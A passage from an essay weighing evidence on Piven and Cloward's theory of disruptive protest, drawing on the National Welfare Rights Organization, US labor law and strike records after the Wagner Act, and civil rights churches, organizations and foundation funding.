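Piven and Cloward attribute the decline to incentives. Women joined local groups for help getting grants for furniture or winter clothes, and once they had the money they had less reason to pay dues or go to meetings. Several state legislatures then abolished special grants, so organizers had little to offer newcomers. The national office could still claim to represent everyone on welfare, which brought it money and official recognition. Its leaders put more of their effort into foundations, conventions and lobbying, where, in Piven and Cloward's view, they had little influence. Meanwhile, nobody had carried out the drive to enroll the unaided families.

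The welfare statistics in *Poor People's Movements* support part of this account:

| Year | Applications for AFDC | Share approved | Families on AFDC | The organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 588,000 | 55% | 745,000 | Does not exist |
| 1963 | 788,000 | 57% | – | A few local groups |
| 1966 | about 900,000 | 64% | – | Wiley opens his office |
| 1968 | 1,088,000 | 70% | 1.5 million | Growing |
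| 1972 | over 1 million | – | 3 million | Shrinking; Wiley leaves |

Welfare applications had risen by about half before the NWRO could have had much effect, and the rolls doubled between 1968 and 1972 even though the organization lost members for part of that time. Piven and Cloward conclude that the real movement consisted of hundreds of thousands of families who claimed benefits without leaders.

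But Piven and Cloward themselves attribute much of the rise in the welfare rolls to institutions. Federal antipoverty programs paid community workers who helped people apply, and lawyers who got courts to strike down rules that kept people off welfare. Piven and Cloward call the federal government the campaign's chief source of resources and legitimacy. They also think the riots of 1964–68 frightened officials into approving more claims, a link that other researchers have tested statistically. The welfare explosion is poor evidence for the strong form of the claim, because government-funded professionals helped produce the disruption.

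### Checking the strategists' memory

Documents from 1966 confirm that Piven and Cloward favored a crisis over a membership drive from the start, as they wrote a decade later. The documents also show that the two understood the problem of incentives before the NWRO had any members. In *The Weight of the Poor* they warned that northern rent strikes had collapsed as soon as landlords made minimal repairs. They hoped their plan would avoid this, since an enrolled family would keep drawing benefits and straining the city's budget whether or not it attended meetings.

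Piven and Cloward's article also seems more optimistic than their book about organizing the poor. It opens by asking how the poor can be organized, and near the end it predicts that if organizers deliver millions of dollars in benefits, recipients will "deliver their loyalties to their benefactors." Wiley was relying on much the same prediction. In the book, Piven and Cloward recall doubting that poor people would keep contributing to an organization, but they also admit that the differences "did not seem so large" at the time, so the disagreement seems to have grown sharper in hindsight.

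Piven and Cloward's forecast of the government's response was partly right. Northern political leaders called for federal action, and President Nixon proposed a minimum income. But Piven and Cloward had expected this from Democrats who needed to hold their coalition together, and they acknowledge that white anger at the disorder helped to put Nixon in office. In a 2015 introduction to the article, Piven writes that "we were not entirely wrong" and notes that in 1972 Nixon's administration took over aid to the aged, blind and disabled but avoided AFDC.

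This testimony is good evidence of who argued for what and why Wiley chose as he did, but it can't show what would have happened if he had chosen otherwise, since nobody ran the enrollment drive on the scale Piven and Cloward wanted. A larger crisis might have won a guaranteed income, or it might have brought cuts sooner. In *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a 1980 critique in the magazine *Dissent*, Timothy Massad therefore calls Piven and Cloward's study of welfare rights a "hypothetical illustration" of their theory.

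### Did the poor need an organization?

Massad accepts that the NWRO can persuasively be called a failure. He attributes this to its form as a national lobby rather than to organization in general. Such a lobby needs members who stay and bring resources, but welfare recipients had little money and moved on and off the rolls. He argues that looser local groups could have coped better with turnover and the need for quick victories. He also thinks that outside support often decides whether protesters win, so disruption can backfire by driving allies away. *Forgotten Feminisms* provides some evidence of this, reporting that the NWRO's incivility scared off allies and that the press turned against it during the fight over Nixon's plan.

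In *Organizing the Poor* (1984), William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler challenged the theory more directly. They argued that organization sometimes dampens disruption and sometimes sustains it, so the useful question is which kinds of organization have each effect, and under what conditions. The NWRO's office campaigns illustrate this. A caseworker could refuse a woman who came alone to ask for a bed. To occupy the office, she needed others who would come on the same morning, someone who knew the regulations, and preferably a lawyer. An organization could provide all of this month after month.

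Piven and Cloward replied in the same journal that they objected only to mass-membership organizations. They had already complained, in the introduction to the 1979 paperback of their book, that critics treated them as enemies of "any form of coherent and coordinated mass action." Massad read that introduction as a retreat from the book's harsher language, but Piven and Cloward's 1966 proposal for a network of organizers supports their claim. The remaining dispute is whether dues, chapters and conventions added anything that such a network could not have supplied.

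Hobsbawm took a position between the two sides. He agreed that attempts to build permanent organizations among groups such as the unemployed had nearly always failed, and that organizations are often at their worst when a revolt breaks out. But he thought they became indispensable "from the second day on," because somebody has to decide which concessions to demand, and victories won without organization tend to disappear. His example was a 1948 revolt of laborers in the Peruvian highlands, which forced large estates to accept collective contracts and was soon forgotten.

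The later history of American welfare is consistent with both Hobsbawm's view and that of his opponents. The share of poor families who received cash assistance fell from 68 percent in 1996, when Congress replaced AFDC, to 23 percent in 2016. When Congress acted, the NWRO had been gone for two decades and the mass unrest of the 1960s had been over for even longer.

### The women's account

Johnnie Tillmon, the NWRO's first chairwoman, started organizing three years before Piven and Cloward published their plan. She was a sharecropper's daughter and former union shop steward who lived in a Los Angeles housing project with her six children. After a few months on welfare, she sent a note to every recipient in the project asking her to come in and discuss her lease and benefits. Three hundred worried women came, and Tillmon reassured and then organized them. By August 1963, they had an office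 where recipients helped one another keep their checks and claim grants.

The historian Premilla Nadasen, interviewed in a program carried by Connecticut Public (2023), describes women elsewhere starting groups in the same way, in their kitchens and in line at the welfare office. If the national body grew out of such groups, the choice between organizing and mobilizing was never entirely Wiley's, because the women would have had their organizations even if he had declined to lead them.

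They also had aims that a count of grants doesn't measure. An organizer reported in 1965 that every welfare-client group in the country put respect at the top of its demands. Tillmon compared welfare to "a super-sexist marriage" in which the government controlled a woman's money and sex life and could leave her whenever it liked. She and other leaders said that raising children was work and deserved an income. Members with these aims had reasons to stay after receiving a grant, and some did. Piven and Cloward write that the groups shrank "until none were left," but *Forgotten Feminisms* reports that local groups kept advocating for recipients for decades.

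People in the NWRO fought constantly over who controlled it. Elected recipients set policy, and organizers were barred from their policy meetings at national conventions. But the paid staff, who were mostly men and largely white, called the members "the ladies" and complained that they wore church clothes and hats to protests when they should have looked poor. In *The National Welfare Rights Movement* (1981), Guida West argues that the organization collapsed because poor black women were supposed to be in charge but middle-class white men came to dominate the work. Wiley's biographers, Nick and Mary Lynn Kotz, report his opposite complaint, that the women had come to care mainly about keeping their positions. Michels said something similar about party officials, but Wiley was a leader complaining about members who had risen to share his power.

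Nadasen's *Welfare Warriors* (2005) treats these women as political thinkers with their own feminism, which changes the meaning of the fight over Nixon's plan. Wiley was prepared to accept some work requirement to make a guaranteed income palatable to the public, but the women were not, because they believed they were already working. They also feared that the alliances he sought with other poor people's groups and the antiwar movement would dilute their cause. Both disputes were about what the movement should pursue, not whether it should organize or disrupt. A network of organizers who answered to nobody would have had to settle the same questions, and would probably have done so without asking the mothers.

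Felicia Kornbluh's *The Battle for Welfare Rights* (2007) shows that members in New York demanded so many formal hearings on their claims that they strained the system meant to handle complaints. Piven and Cloward had also recommended hearings, for individual cases. Their theory includes grievance procedures among the ways officials calm people down, but here recipients used one as another way to overload the bureaucracy.

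The women gained full control when Tillmon replaced Wiley, but by then the money was running out. Hostility to welfare had grown with the rolls, and donations and contract funds had shrunk. The organization had dismissed staff, which made tensions worse. Tillmon also lacked Wiley's skill at raising money. The network Piven and Cloward preferred would also have needed donors, and would have been asking them to fund a deliberate welfare crisis.

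## Legal history and strike records of US unions after 1935

Industrial workers, another of Piven and Cloward's four cases, kept their organizations much longer than welfare recipients did. After two years of large strikes, Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act. It gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, bargain with their employers and strike. Unions grew for about two decades afterwards, but have since lost most of their share of the workforce and strike far less. Some scholars blame the legal system that began with the Act for this decline, while others think unions would have been weaker without it.

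### What the Act gave unions and what they accepted

Before 1935, a union that wanted an employer to deal with it usually had to strike or threaten to. The National Labor Relations Act created another route through a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board. The Board decided which jobs belonged together in a "bargaining unit" and held an election among the workers in it. If a majority voted for a union, the Board certified it as the representative of everyone in the unit, and the employer had to bargain with it in good faith. This bargaining was expected to produce a written contract for a fixed term. The Act also banned company unions, which employers set up and controlled.

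The Wagner Act placed no limits on strikes, but unions came to depend on the National Labor Relations Board. The Board decided which workers belonged to each bargaining unit, and in 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that only the Board could ask a court to enforce its orders, according to Klare's *Judicial Deradicalization of the Wagner Act* (1978). A union that had won its case could not get the order enforced if the Board chose not to act. Contracts also brought obligations, since employers expected uninterrupted work in return for signing them.

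In the late 1930s, disruption and the Act's legal procedures strengthened each other. Many employers defied the Act at first, hoping that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Klare argues that it "became law" only when workers forced employers to obey it. General Motors and US Steel both agreed to deal with unions before the Court upheld the Act in April 1937, and Klare traces both decisions to the sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, that winter. Blanc reports in *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes* that the Board made employers rehire workers they had fired for union activity, and that in 1938 and 1939 it certified 31 percent of unions based on signed cards, without an election.

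### Why Congress passed it

Piven and Cloward credit the strikes. *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation* (Goldfield 1989) similarly argues that worker insurgency and radical organization limited what politicians could do. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold disagreed in a published exchange with Goldfield, *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield 1990), giving more weight to the liberal Democrats who entered Congress after the 1934 election and to the failure of President Franklin Roosevelt's main recovery program, the National Industrial Recovery Act.

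Jorgenson's *Labor Law for Whom?* summarizes the different numbers the two sides rely on. Skocpol and Finegold point out that strike volume fell between 1934 and 1935, so Congress acted when the pressure was easing. Goldfield points to union membership, which he says rose by 20 percent in 1934. Moody's *Worker insurgency and the New Deal* reports a smaller rise, from 2.69 million to 3.09 million, nearly all of which replaced members unions had lost the year before.

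Timing is a problem for Goldfield's argument. Congress rejected Wagner's first bill in June 1934, in the middle of the strike wave, and passed essentially the same bill a year later. Massad notes that between those votes the Democrats won majorities of 45 in the Senate and 219 in the House. Goldfield replies that protest influenced the election and that the bill was already certain to pass when the Supreme Court struck down the recovery program in 1935. The Senate had already voted for it by then. But Blanc objects that Goldfield offers no evidence that protest, rather than a general shift in opinion, elected those Democrats. He also observes that a far larger share of the workforce struck in 1919 than in any year of the 1930s, and that the government responded with repression.

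Massad raises the same difficulty about an earlier reform, Section 7(a) of the recovery act, which in June 1933 promised workers the right to organize but had no effective means of enforcement. Strikes had been rare from 1928 to 1932 and surged only after it passed, so he concludes that the law provoked them. Moody replies that the number of workers going on strike each month had already grown sevenfold between February and June. But that growth started from a low level. About a quarter of a million workers struck in those months, compared with 2.6 million in 1933 and 1934 together, and Moody attributes part of the growth to an economic upturn that spring.

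Strikes probably put labor law on the agenda, and the election decided what kind of law could pass. The next great strike wave, in 1946, fits this reading. Strikes that year led to more than five times as many lost working days as in 1937, the peak year for strikes during the Depression, according to Massad, and a newly Republican Congress responded by restricting unions. Piven and Cloward's emphasis on electoral conditions allows for this, but it also means that more disruption will not reliably win more concessions.

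### How the law narrowed the strike

The Supreme Court began to limit strikes almost as soon as it had upheld the Act. In the *Mackay Radio* case of 1938, a company had taken back all its strikers except five who were active in the union. The Court ruled in favor of the five. But it said in passing, on a point the Board had not contested, that an employer may hire permanent replacements for strikers if it has not otherwise broken the law. Workers still had the right to strike, but they could lose their jobs to replacements if they did.

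*Fansteel* (1939) removed legal protection from sit-down strikes, in which workers occupy the plant. Employers could now dismiss the occupiers without having to rehire them. The tactic had beaten General Motors two years earlier, and it worked because an employer cannot bring replacements into an occupied plant. In *Sands Manufacturing*, the same year, the Court let a company dismiss workers who refused to work in a dispute over the meaning of their contract, although the contract did not forbid strikes.

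During the Second World War, union leaders promised not to strike. In exchange, the National War Labor Board required union members to remain members for the length of their contract, which protected unions' membership and income. Klare says that leaders also took seats on government boards, where they grew more distant from their members and were expected to discipline them. This is a very clear example of the bargain that critics of access describe. Yet unions grew considerably during the war, and the strike wave of 1946, soon after the war ended, showed that the pledge had not destroyed workers' ability to strike.

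The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 imposed more lasting limits. It banned secondary boycotts, in which workers put pressure on a firm that does business with their employer, which made it harder for workers at different companies to help one another. It banned contracts that required an employer to hire only union members, and it let states also ban contracts that required workers to join or pay a union after being hired. It exposed unions to lawsuits for breaking a contract. It also barred strikers who had lost their jobs to permanent replacements from voting on whether the workplace kept its union, although the replacements could vote. Congress partly reversed this rule in 1959 by letting such strikers vote during the first twelve months of a strike.

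Later rulings concerned the no-strike clause, a union's promise not to strike while its contract is in force. *Legal Limits on Labor Militancy* (McCammon 1990) reports that about 95 percent of contracts had one by the 1980s. In return, employers agreed to let an outside arbitrator settle disputes over the contract. In *Lincoln Mills* (1957), the Supreme Court held that courts could enforce this exchange, and in *Boys Markets* (1970) it allowed judges to order strikers back to work. Employers did not have to bargain over decisions about investment, new technology or, from 1981, plant closings, and unions could not legally strike over them.

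McCammon also tracked unauthorized, or "wildcat," strikes, approximating them by the number of strikes during a contract. In manufacturing they fell from 758 in 1969 to 134 in 1980, and the decline began at about the time of *Boys Markets*. But in mining they rose from 508 in 1970 to 1,385 in 1976 under the same law, because miners at one pit would walk out in support of those at another. Court orders were evidently much less effective where workers were willing to defy them together. Mine owners then demanded a contract that let them fire people for starting wildcat strikes. The miners struck over this demand for nearly four months in 1977–78 and lost, and wildcat strikes in mining dropped to 236 in 1978.

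The aims of strikes also changed. Strikes over control of the workplace, including job security, plant management and union recognition, fell from about 40 per million workers in the late 1940s to nine in 1980. Strikes over pay and hours stayed at roughly 40 per million from the 1940s on. Up to 1980, then, the record shows that workers struck over a narrower range of issues but did not generally lose the ability to strike. This is close to what Selznick's theory predicts, since employers conceded money but kept control of decisions.

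### Klare's argument and the replies

In Klare's view, this narrowing began with the early court decisions. He finds six goals in the Wagner Act: industrial peace, collective bargaining, more equal bargaining power, free choice of representatives, higher purchasing power for workers, and industrial democracy, meaning a say for workers in how their workplaces were run. The last goals were radical if read literally, and employers feared them. The Supreme Court instead treated the Act mainly as a set of rules for reaching contracts, and let the fairness of those contracts depend on the relative strength of the two sides.

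In Klare's account, the judges came to see unions as trustees of industrial peace that owed the public responsible behavior and had to keep their members in line. The judges also assumed that unions existed to negotiate the price of labor, not to help direct production. Union leaders gradually adopted the same view. Klare does not allege a conspiracy. Many of the decisions were victories for unions at the time, but he thinks they "contained the seeds of long-term defeats."

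His evidence shows how judges reasoned, and he says he is not claiming that their decisions directly caused the later caution of unions. Rising wages and the expulsion of Communists from union office, among other things, could also have produced that caution. The restrictions may also have come less from the Act than from the politics that followed. Blanc argues that unions' opponents began a successful counterattack in 1938, when Republicans gained seats and conservative craft unions joined employers in attacking the Board for favoring their industrial rivals. On this view, unions lost ground because they lacked political power, and they would have done better with more access.

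Defenders of the Act also argue that it enabled unions to last, which strikes alone could not do. American workers often won strikes before 1935, but their unions rarely survived the next recession or determined employer. Massad gives the example of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union that refused to sign contracts. It won a textile strike in Lawrence, Massachusetts, in 1912 but could not protect the workers from reprisals afterwards. Studies going back to the 1950s have also found that union members earn more than comparable nonmembers.

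The Wagner Act excluded farm, domestic and government workers, and with them about two-thirds of black workers, partly to win the votes of southern Democrats. If legal recognition weakened movements, these groups should have fared better than factory workers, but Blanc reports that their unions grew much less in the decades after 1937. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, though the comparison is rough and exaggerates the benefit of the law. Farm and domestic workers would have been hard to organize anyway, because they were poor, scattered and often faced violent employers.

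Piven and Cloward called unionization a victory worth winning, but complained that factory workers had more political influence before they had unions than after. Both claims can be true. A worker in 1955 had a pension, a grievance procedure and higher pay, but was probably less able to frighten Congress than a sit-down striker in 1937.

### The decline in strikes and membership

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers since 1947. The table shows that count alongside union density, the share of wage and salary workers who belong to a union.

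| Year | Large stoppages | Union density |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 470 | about one-third |
| 1970 | 381 | a little over one-quarter |
| 1983 | 81 | 20.1% |
| 2009 | 5 | 12.3% |
| 2023 | 33 | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 31 | 9.9% |

The density figures before 1983 come from different sources and are only roughly comparable with the later ones. The stoppage count also leaves out small strikes, which are the majority.

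Union density was already falling in the late 1950s, while large strikes remained common through the 1970s and then collapsed within a few years. Most of the legal limits were decades old by then. Employers had been free to hire permanent replacements for strikers since 1938, for example, but press reports suggest that they did so more often in the 1980s, after President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Since the law already allowed the practice, something else must explain the increase.

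Employer resistance is one possible explanation. White (2026) reports that the Board held an average of more than 7,500 union elections a year in the 1970s, but no more than 2,000 in any year since 2009. Unions are evidently seeking elections much less often, as one would expect if employers had learned to defeat them there. But the drop could also reflect the fact that unions with fewer members have less money for campaigns. The effect of employer resistance is also hard to separate from that of the law. Employers fought unions in the 1930s too, but the early Board banned most of their anti-union propaganda and acted quickly against firings. Taft-Hartley slowed that process and reduced the penalties.

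Trade and the shift from factories to services also removed many union jobs. These causes could explain why union density fell from 16.8 percent in 1983 to 5.9 percent in 2024 among private employers, but only from 36.7 to 32.2 percent in government, where services such as firefighting do not compete with imports. But elected officials are also less likely than companies to fight a union, so employer resistance could explain the same difference.

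Comparing the United States with Canada helps separate the effects of economic change from those of labor law, since Canada's economy is similar and at least as open to trade. Canadian union density fell from 38 percent in 1981 to 29 percent in 2022, according to Statistics Canada, a much smaller proportional decline than in the United States. Trade and the shift to services therefore cannot explain most of the American decline on their own. Limits on striking may have made unions less militant, but they also explain the loss of members poorly. Canadian law generally forbids strikes while a contract is in force, and Canadian unions still declined less. Many American public employees have no legal right to strike, yet unions have kept their members best in the public sector.

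An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Act brought so much industrial peace that workers had less need for unions. This could explain some of the slow early decline, but it does not fit the strike record well, since workers kept striking over pay at about the same rate until 1980.

The explanation that fits most of this evidence is employer resistance, which the law did little to deter. It gives institutionalization a smaller and more specific role than critics of collective bargaining such as Klare do. Unions had come to rely on elections run by a government agency to gain new members, and they had few other ways to recruit when employers learned to win or delay those elections.

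### The legal channel in 2025 and 2026

That reliance became a bigger problem in January 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the Labor Board. The Board needs three members to decide cases and was left with two. Its regional offices could still hold elections, but an employer could leave a case unresolved by appealing. The Senate confirmed two new members in December 2025, which allowed the Board to decide cases again.

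Federal employees, who bargain under a separate law, lost more. In March 2025 Trump used that law's national security exception to end bargaining at agencies that employ most unionized federal workers. Several agencies then canceled their union contracts. The House of Representatives voted in December 2025 to restore the bargaining rights, but a House vote alone could not do so. Federal workers may not legally strike, and their unions responded mainly with lawsuits. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the right to bargain had proved much easier to take back than the right to vote.

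Some organizers hope that workers will strike more if the legal channel stops working. Workers did so in 1933 and 1934, when the government's first labor boards had little power. By Moody's count, more than 1.2 million workers struck in those two years for union recognition or for a workplace closed to nonmembers. Only about 149,000 voted in the boards' elections between August 1933 and January 1935.

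The record since 1980 gives less support to that hope. The number of Board elections has fallen by more than 70 percent since the 1970s, and the number of large strikes has fallen even further. Workers in 1934 could also use tactics that are now illegal or much riskier, such as occupying a plant or boycotting their employer's customers. The best evidence of a return to the older pattern would be more strikes by nonunion workers demanding recognition. An increase in large stoppages would be weaker evidence, because most of those are contract disputes at employers that already have a union.

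## Civil rights archives and interviews on churches, organizations and funders

The civil rights movement in the American South broke segregation rules openly and on a large scale, and it had far more organizations behind it than welfare recipients did. Black southerners belonged to churches, attended black colleges and joined branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) long before the protests of the 1950s. Scholars disagree about whether these organizations made the protests possible or held them back.

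### Churches and local movement centers

For *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris interviewed the protests' organizers and read the records they left. He concluded that mass protest rarely erupts among unorganized people. He attributes mass protest to activists working through a "well-developed indigenous base," meaning the institutions, leaders, communication networks, money and culture that a dominated group already has. *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023) quotes this passage. The black church was central to this base. Oliver (2014), in *lecture/reading notes for Social Movements classes*, connects the church's importance to the huge growth of southern cities between 1940 and 1960.

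The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, is the standard example. After police arrested Rosa Parks in December 1955 for refusing to give up her seat, Jo Ann Robinson, a college teacher who led a black women's civic group, had tens of thousands of leaflets copied overnight. Ministers announced the boycott on Sunday, and black passengers stayed off the buses on Monday. For more than a year, churches held mass meetings, collected money and helped run a car pool. Morris calls a body that plans and coordinates protest in one community a "local movement center". In Montgomery, this was a new coalition led by Martin Luther King.

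The boycotters had permanent organizations in their churches, which had buildings, salaried leaders and regular collections. Black congregations paid their own ministers, so white employers could not fire them. This suggests that an independent income protected the ability to disrupt more than informality did.

The NAACP's national office preferred lawsuits and expected its branches to follow national policy. The organization was also an easy target, and in 1956 an Alabama court barred it from operating in the state. Within days Fred Shuttlesworth, a Birmingham minister, and others set up a church-based replacement, which later helped organize the Birmingham protests of 1963.

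### The sit-ins before Greensboro

On February 1, 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. Within about two months, students were holding sit-ins in some seventy southern cities. Activists had used the tactic before. SNCC Digital Gateway lists sit-ins in Washington in 1943, St. Louis in 1949, Baltimore in 1953 and Durham in 1957. Morris found that activists held sit-ins in more than a dozen cities between 1957 and 1960, often through NAACP youth councils, and that organizers in different cities frequently knew one another. This history suggests that the 1960 sit-ins were less spontaneous than their rapid spread makes them look, which weakens them as support for Piven and Cloward.

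Morris largely agrees with Piven and Cloward that the NAACP's national office was reluctant to help sit-in protesters. The office declined to back a youth council's sit-in in Wichita, Kansas, in 1958. Morris reports that its lawyers did not defend the Greensboro four either, so the students called Floyd McKissick, a lawyer they knew who had worked with NAACP youth groups. NAACP members' friendships still helped the protest spread.

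The local Greensboro NAACP, by contrast, endorsed the students, who used telephone networks built over the preceding months to alert other black campuses, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. A branch or congregation could decide in an evening to act, while a national office had a legal strategy, a reputation and a budget to protect. The difference between local bodies and national bureaucracies explains the record better than a general rule about organization.

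The NAACP's national office still deserves some credit for training many of the people who later bypassed it. Ruby Hurley, who became its youth secretary in 1943, organized youth councils and college chapters with 25,000 members, according to the National Women's History Museum's *The Sit-In Movement*. The King Institute's *Sit-ins* notes that many protesters belonged to NAACP youth groups, although their movement implicitly challenged the NAACP's reliance on the courts.

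Interviews like Morris's are good for establishing who knew whom and who made the first call, which newspapers seldom reported. But organizers have reasons to remember a campaign as more planned than it was. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* also points out that qualitative studies of the sit-ins select on the dependent variable, meaning they examine only places where protest happened. If churches were equally active in towns without protests, they cannot explain why protests happened in some towns and not others.

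### What the event counts add

Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) used counts of events reported in *The New York Times*. McAdam found that groups based in churches, colleges and NAACP chapters started much of the recorded protest in the late 1950s. Formal civil rights organizations became more prominent in the early 1960s, while protest was increasing. This counts somewhat against the view that formal organization suppresses protest, although a national newspaper was probably more likely to report events led by well-known organizations.

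McAdam did not think organization was enough. *Social Movements*, by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, lists the political changes he also considered important, including the growth of the black vote, its shift to the Democratic Party and American competition for influence in newly independent countries. These changes made the federal government more vulnerable to protest. Piven and Cloward also emphasize the Democrats' need for black votes, so the two accounts differ mainly over how much organizations contributed.

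Comparing cities with and without sit-ins is a better test. *From Protest to Organization* reports that Kenneth Andrews and Michael Biggs, who published such an analysis of the 1960 wave in 2006, found only modest positive effects of movement organizations. They found that a core of committed activists mattered more than a large membership. They also found that news reports did a great deal to spread the sit-ins from one city to another, but found little evidence that personal networks did. Morris therefore seems right that organization helped, but he probably overstated the role of ties between cities. The finding about committed activists is close to what Piven and Cloward recommended, a network of organizers without a mass membership.

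### Whether the money came before the protest

Few black southerners could give much money, so some scholars looked outside the movement for the source of its strength. McCarthy and Zald argued in the 1970s that professional organizations with outside funding accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by combining newspaper data on black protest with data on funding. They asked whether the money arrived before the protest and whether it went to moderates or militants.

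*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on Jenkins and Eckert's work and related research, reports that protest preceded outside funding, so foundations did not start the civil rights movement. The funding went mainly to moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that foundations "channeled" the movement.

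Channeling means steering a movement toward moderate forms of action through funding, law or recognition. A funder can do this without changing anyone's mind, by helping moderate groups grow while militant groups run short of money. Channeling can also happen when a group changes its plans to please a donor. Jenkins and Eckert's data fit the first process well but provide much less evidence of the second. Some grants went to known militants, apparently to support them, and the funding did not seem to distract the movement from a more militant "Black power" agenda.

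In a 1984 study of seven civil rights organizations, Herbert Haines found that outside funding rose between 1950 and 1970, and he concluded that militancy by radicals increased donations to moderates. The National Urban League, a moderate group with close ties to business, was receiving more than $10 million a year by 1970, while none of the other six ever reached $3.5 million. Donors frightened by protests and riots may have wanted to help black communities as well as calm them, and funding totals can't distinguish between those motives.

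Funding moderate work did not always make the movement more moderate. From 1962, foundations paid for southern voter registration through the Voter Education Project, which the Kennedy administration encouraged partly because it wanted fewer street confrontations. According to The Forge, a magazine for organizers, Evan Faulkenbury's history of the project, *Poll Power*, shows that funders and the movement influenced each other. In Mississippi, registering voters proved to be one of the most confrontational things an activist could do. Opponents responded with beatings and murders, and the work led to the Freedom Democrats' challenge at Atlantic City.

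### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

A researcher needs letters and minutes from both sides to find out whether a donor changed a group's plans. Francis used such records in *The Price of Civil Rights* to study the NAACP and the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland had inherited about a million dollars and objected to the capitalist system that produced it, so he gave it to a board of left-wing activists to spend. He told them not to control the policies of the groups they supported.

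Megan Ming Francis argues that the Fund nevertheless practiced "movement capture," using its money to move the NAACP's agenda from racial violence to education. Through the 1920s the NAACP concentrated on lynching and mob violence. It held mass demonstrations, persuaded two presidents to condemn mob violence and got an antilynching bill through the House, though not the Senate. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923) it persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair.

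Francis coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940, eleven a year, for discussion of racial violence, education, labor and voting. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, and education then rose sharply. In May 1929, about two years before that rise, the Fund had stopped accepting applications and begun designing projects itself. The plans for its work with the NAACP changed as follows:

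| Date | Plan | Money | Place of racial violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | Publicity for the antilynching bill | $3,365.50 granted | The whole purpose |
| 1924 | James Weldon Johnson's advice to the Fund | No total | First of five recommendations; school funding came last |
| October 1929 | Campaign on schools, voting, railroads and juries | About $300,000 proposed | $10,000, the smallest item |
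| May 1930 | Lawsuits on schools, railroad cars, juries and housing | $100,000 approved | Not one of the four areas |
| 1933 | Lawsuits on schools and transportation | $10,000 approved, half the request | None |
| 1934 | Lawsuits on schools | The same reduced budget | None |

The NAACP badly needed the money. No foundation or individual had given it $1,000 or more before the Fund did. Walter White, who handled the proposal for the NAACP, was slow to supply the figures that Morris Ernst of the Fund wanted. When White finally sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he added, "I have no pride of authorship." The committee overseeing the grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

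The main objection is that the NAACP's leaders were using the Fund for their own ends. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) announced a debate on the matter between Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt, called "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" Johnson, the NAACP's longtime secretary, also sat on the Fund's board and on the committee that drew up the plans. Many of the Fund's directors cared most about organized labor, and the board approved the lawsuits by six votes to five. In *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center* (2025), Goluboff recalls treating the legal plan that came out of the grant as evidence that the NAACP was relatively uninterested in black workers. If that is right, the Fund did not get the labor program that many of its directors preferred.

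Francis answers that calling the shift strategic ignores the unequal position of black leaders who depended on white donors. Johnson privately told White that Ernst wanted "the legalistic" plans included but that White "ought to make ours," which supports the view that they had different priorities. White's letters to Ernst in March 1930 are weaker evidence, because in them he complains about vagueness and repeated requests for costs, not about the omission of lynching. In 1933, however, after the Fund had cut back its plans, White protested to its committee about the abandonment of issues the NAACP cared about.

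Other causes contributed to the change. The Depression shrank the Fund's assets, and the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided in 1934 that the remaining money would cover only education. Lynching had also become less common. The Tuskegee Institute counted 51 black victims in 1922 and seven in 1929, although the number rose to 20 in 1930. The minutes are ambiguous too, because a board discusses the projects it has money for, whatever its members think most urgent. Francis acknowledges that the change was incomplete, since the NAACP kept lobbying Congress for an antilynching law.

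The letters are good evidence that the Fund influenced which lawsuits the NAACP brought, but much weaker evidence that it made the organization more moderate. The antilynching campaign had already relied heavily on publicity, lobbying and litigation, and its funders were radicals. The school cases led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, which declared segregated public schools unconstitutional, while Congress did not pass an antilynching law until 2022. Nobody can know what a well-funded campaign against racial violence would have achieved.

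### After the Voting Rights Act

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave black southerners federal protection when they registered and voted. Bayard Rustin, who had organized the 1963 March on Washington, argued in 1965 that the movement should turn from protest to politics. Piven and Cloward thought this turn helped end the movement. In their account, leaders went into electoral politics, government agencies and antipoverty programs, leaving few people to organize the defiance that had won the Act.

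According to Facing South's *The People of Claiborne County* (1982), the share of eligible black Mississippians registered to vote rose from 6.7 percent to more than 60 percent after the Act. The number of black elected officials in the state rose from 29 in 1968 to 387, the most in any state. But the gains in office came slowly. White officials used redistricting and other rules to dilute the black vote, and removing some of these barriers took years of lawsuits.

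Kenneth Andrews compared Mississippi counties to find out what helped black residents benefit from the new laws. *Social Movements and Policy Implementation* attributes the differences to "movement infrastructure," meaning local leaders, organizational structure and resources. It compares poverty programs from 1965 to 1971 and finds that counties with stronger infrastructure received more money for community action programs, which were supposed to involve poor people in running them. Andrews's book *Freedom Is a Constant Struggle* extends the comparison to elections. According to *Soc 924*, a set of course notes on the book, earlier mobilization helped elect black officials even after accounting for the black share of the population and the number of black candidates.

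In the book's case studies, activists in Holmes County built a strong organization and became deeply involved in the poverty programs despite attempts to keep them out. Participation in the programs stayed high for years. Organizers had less success in Bolivar County, where plantations dominated the economy. The sustained participation in Holmes suggests that access to government money did not simply absorb the activists there.

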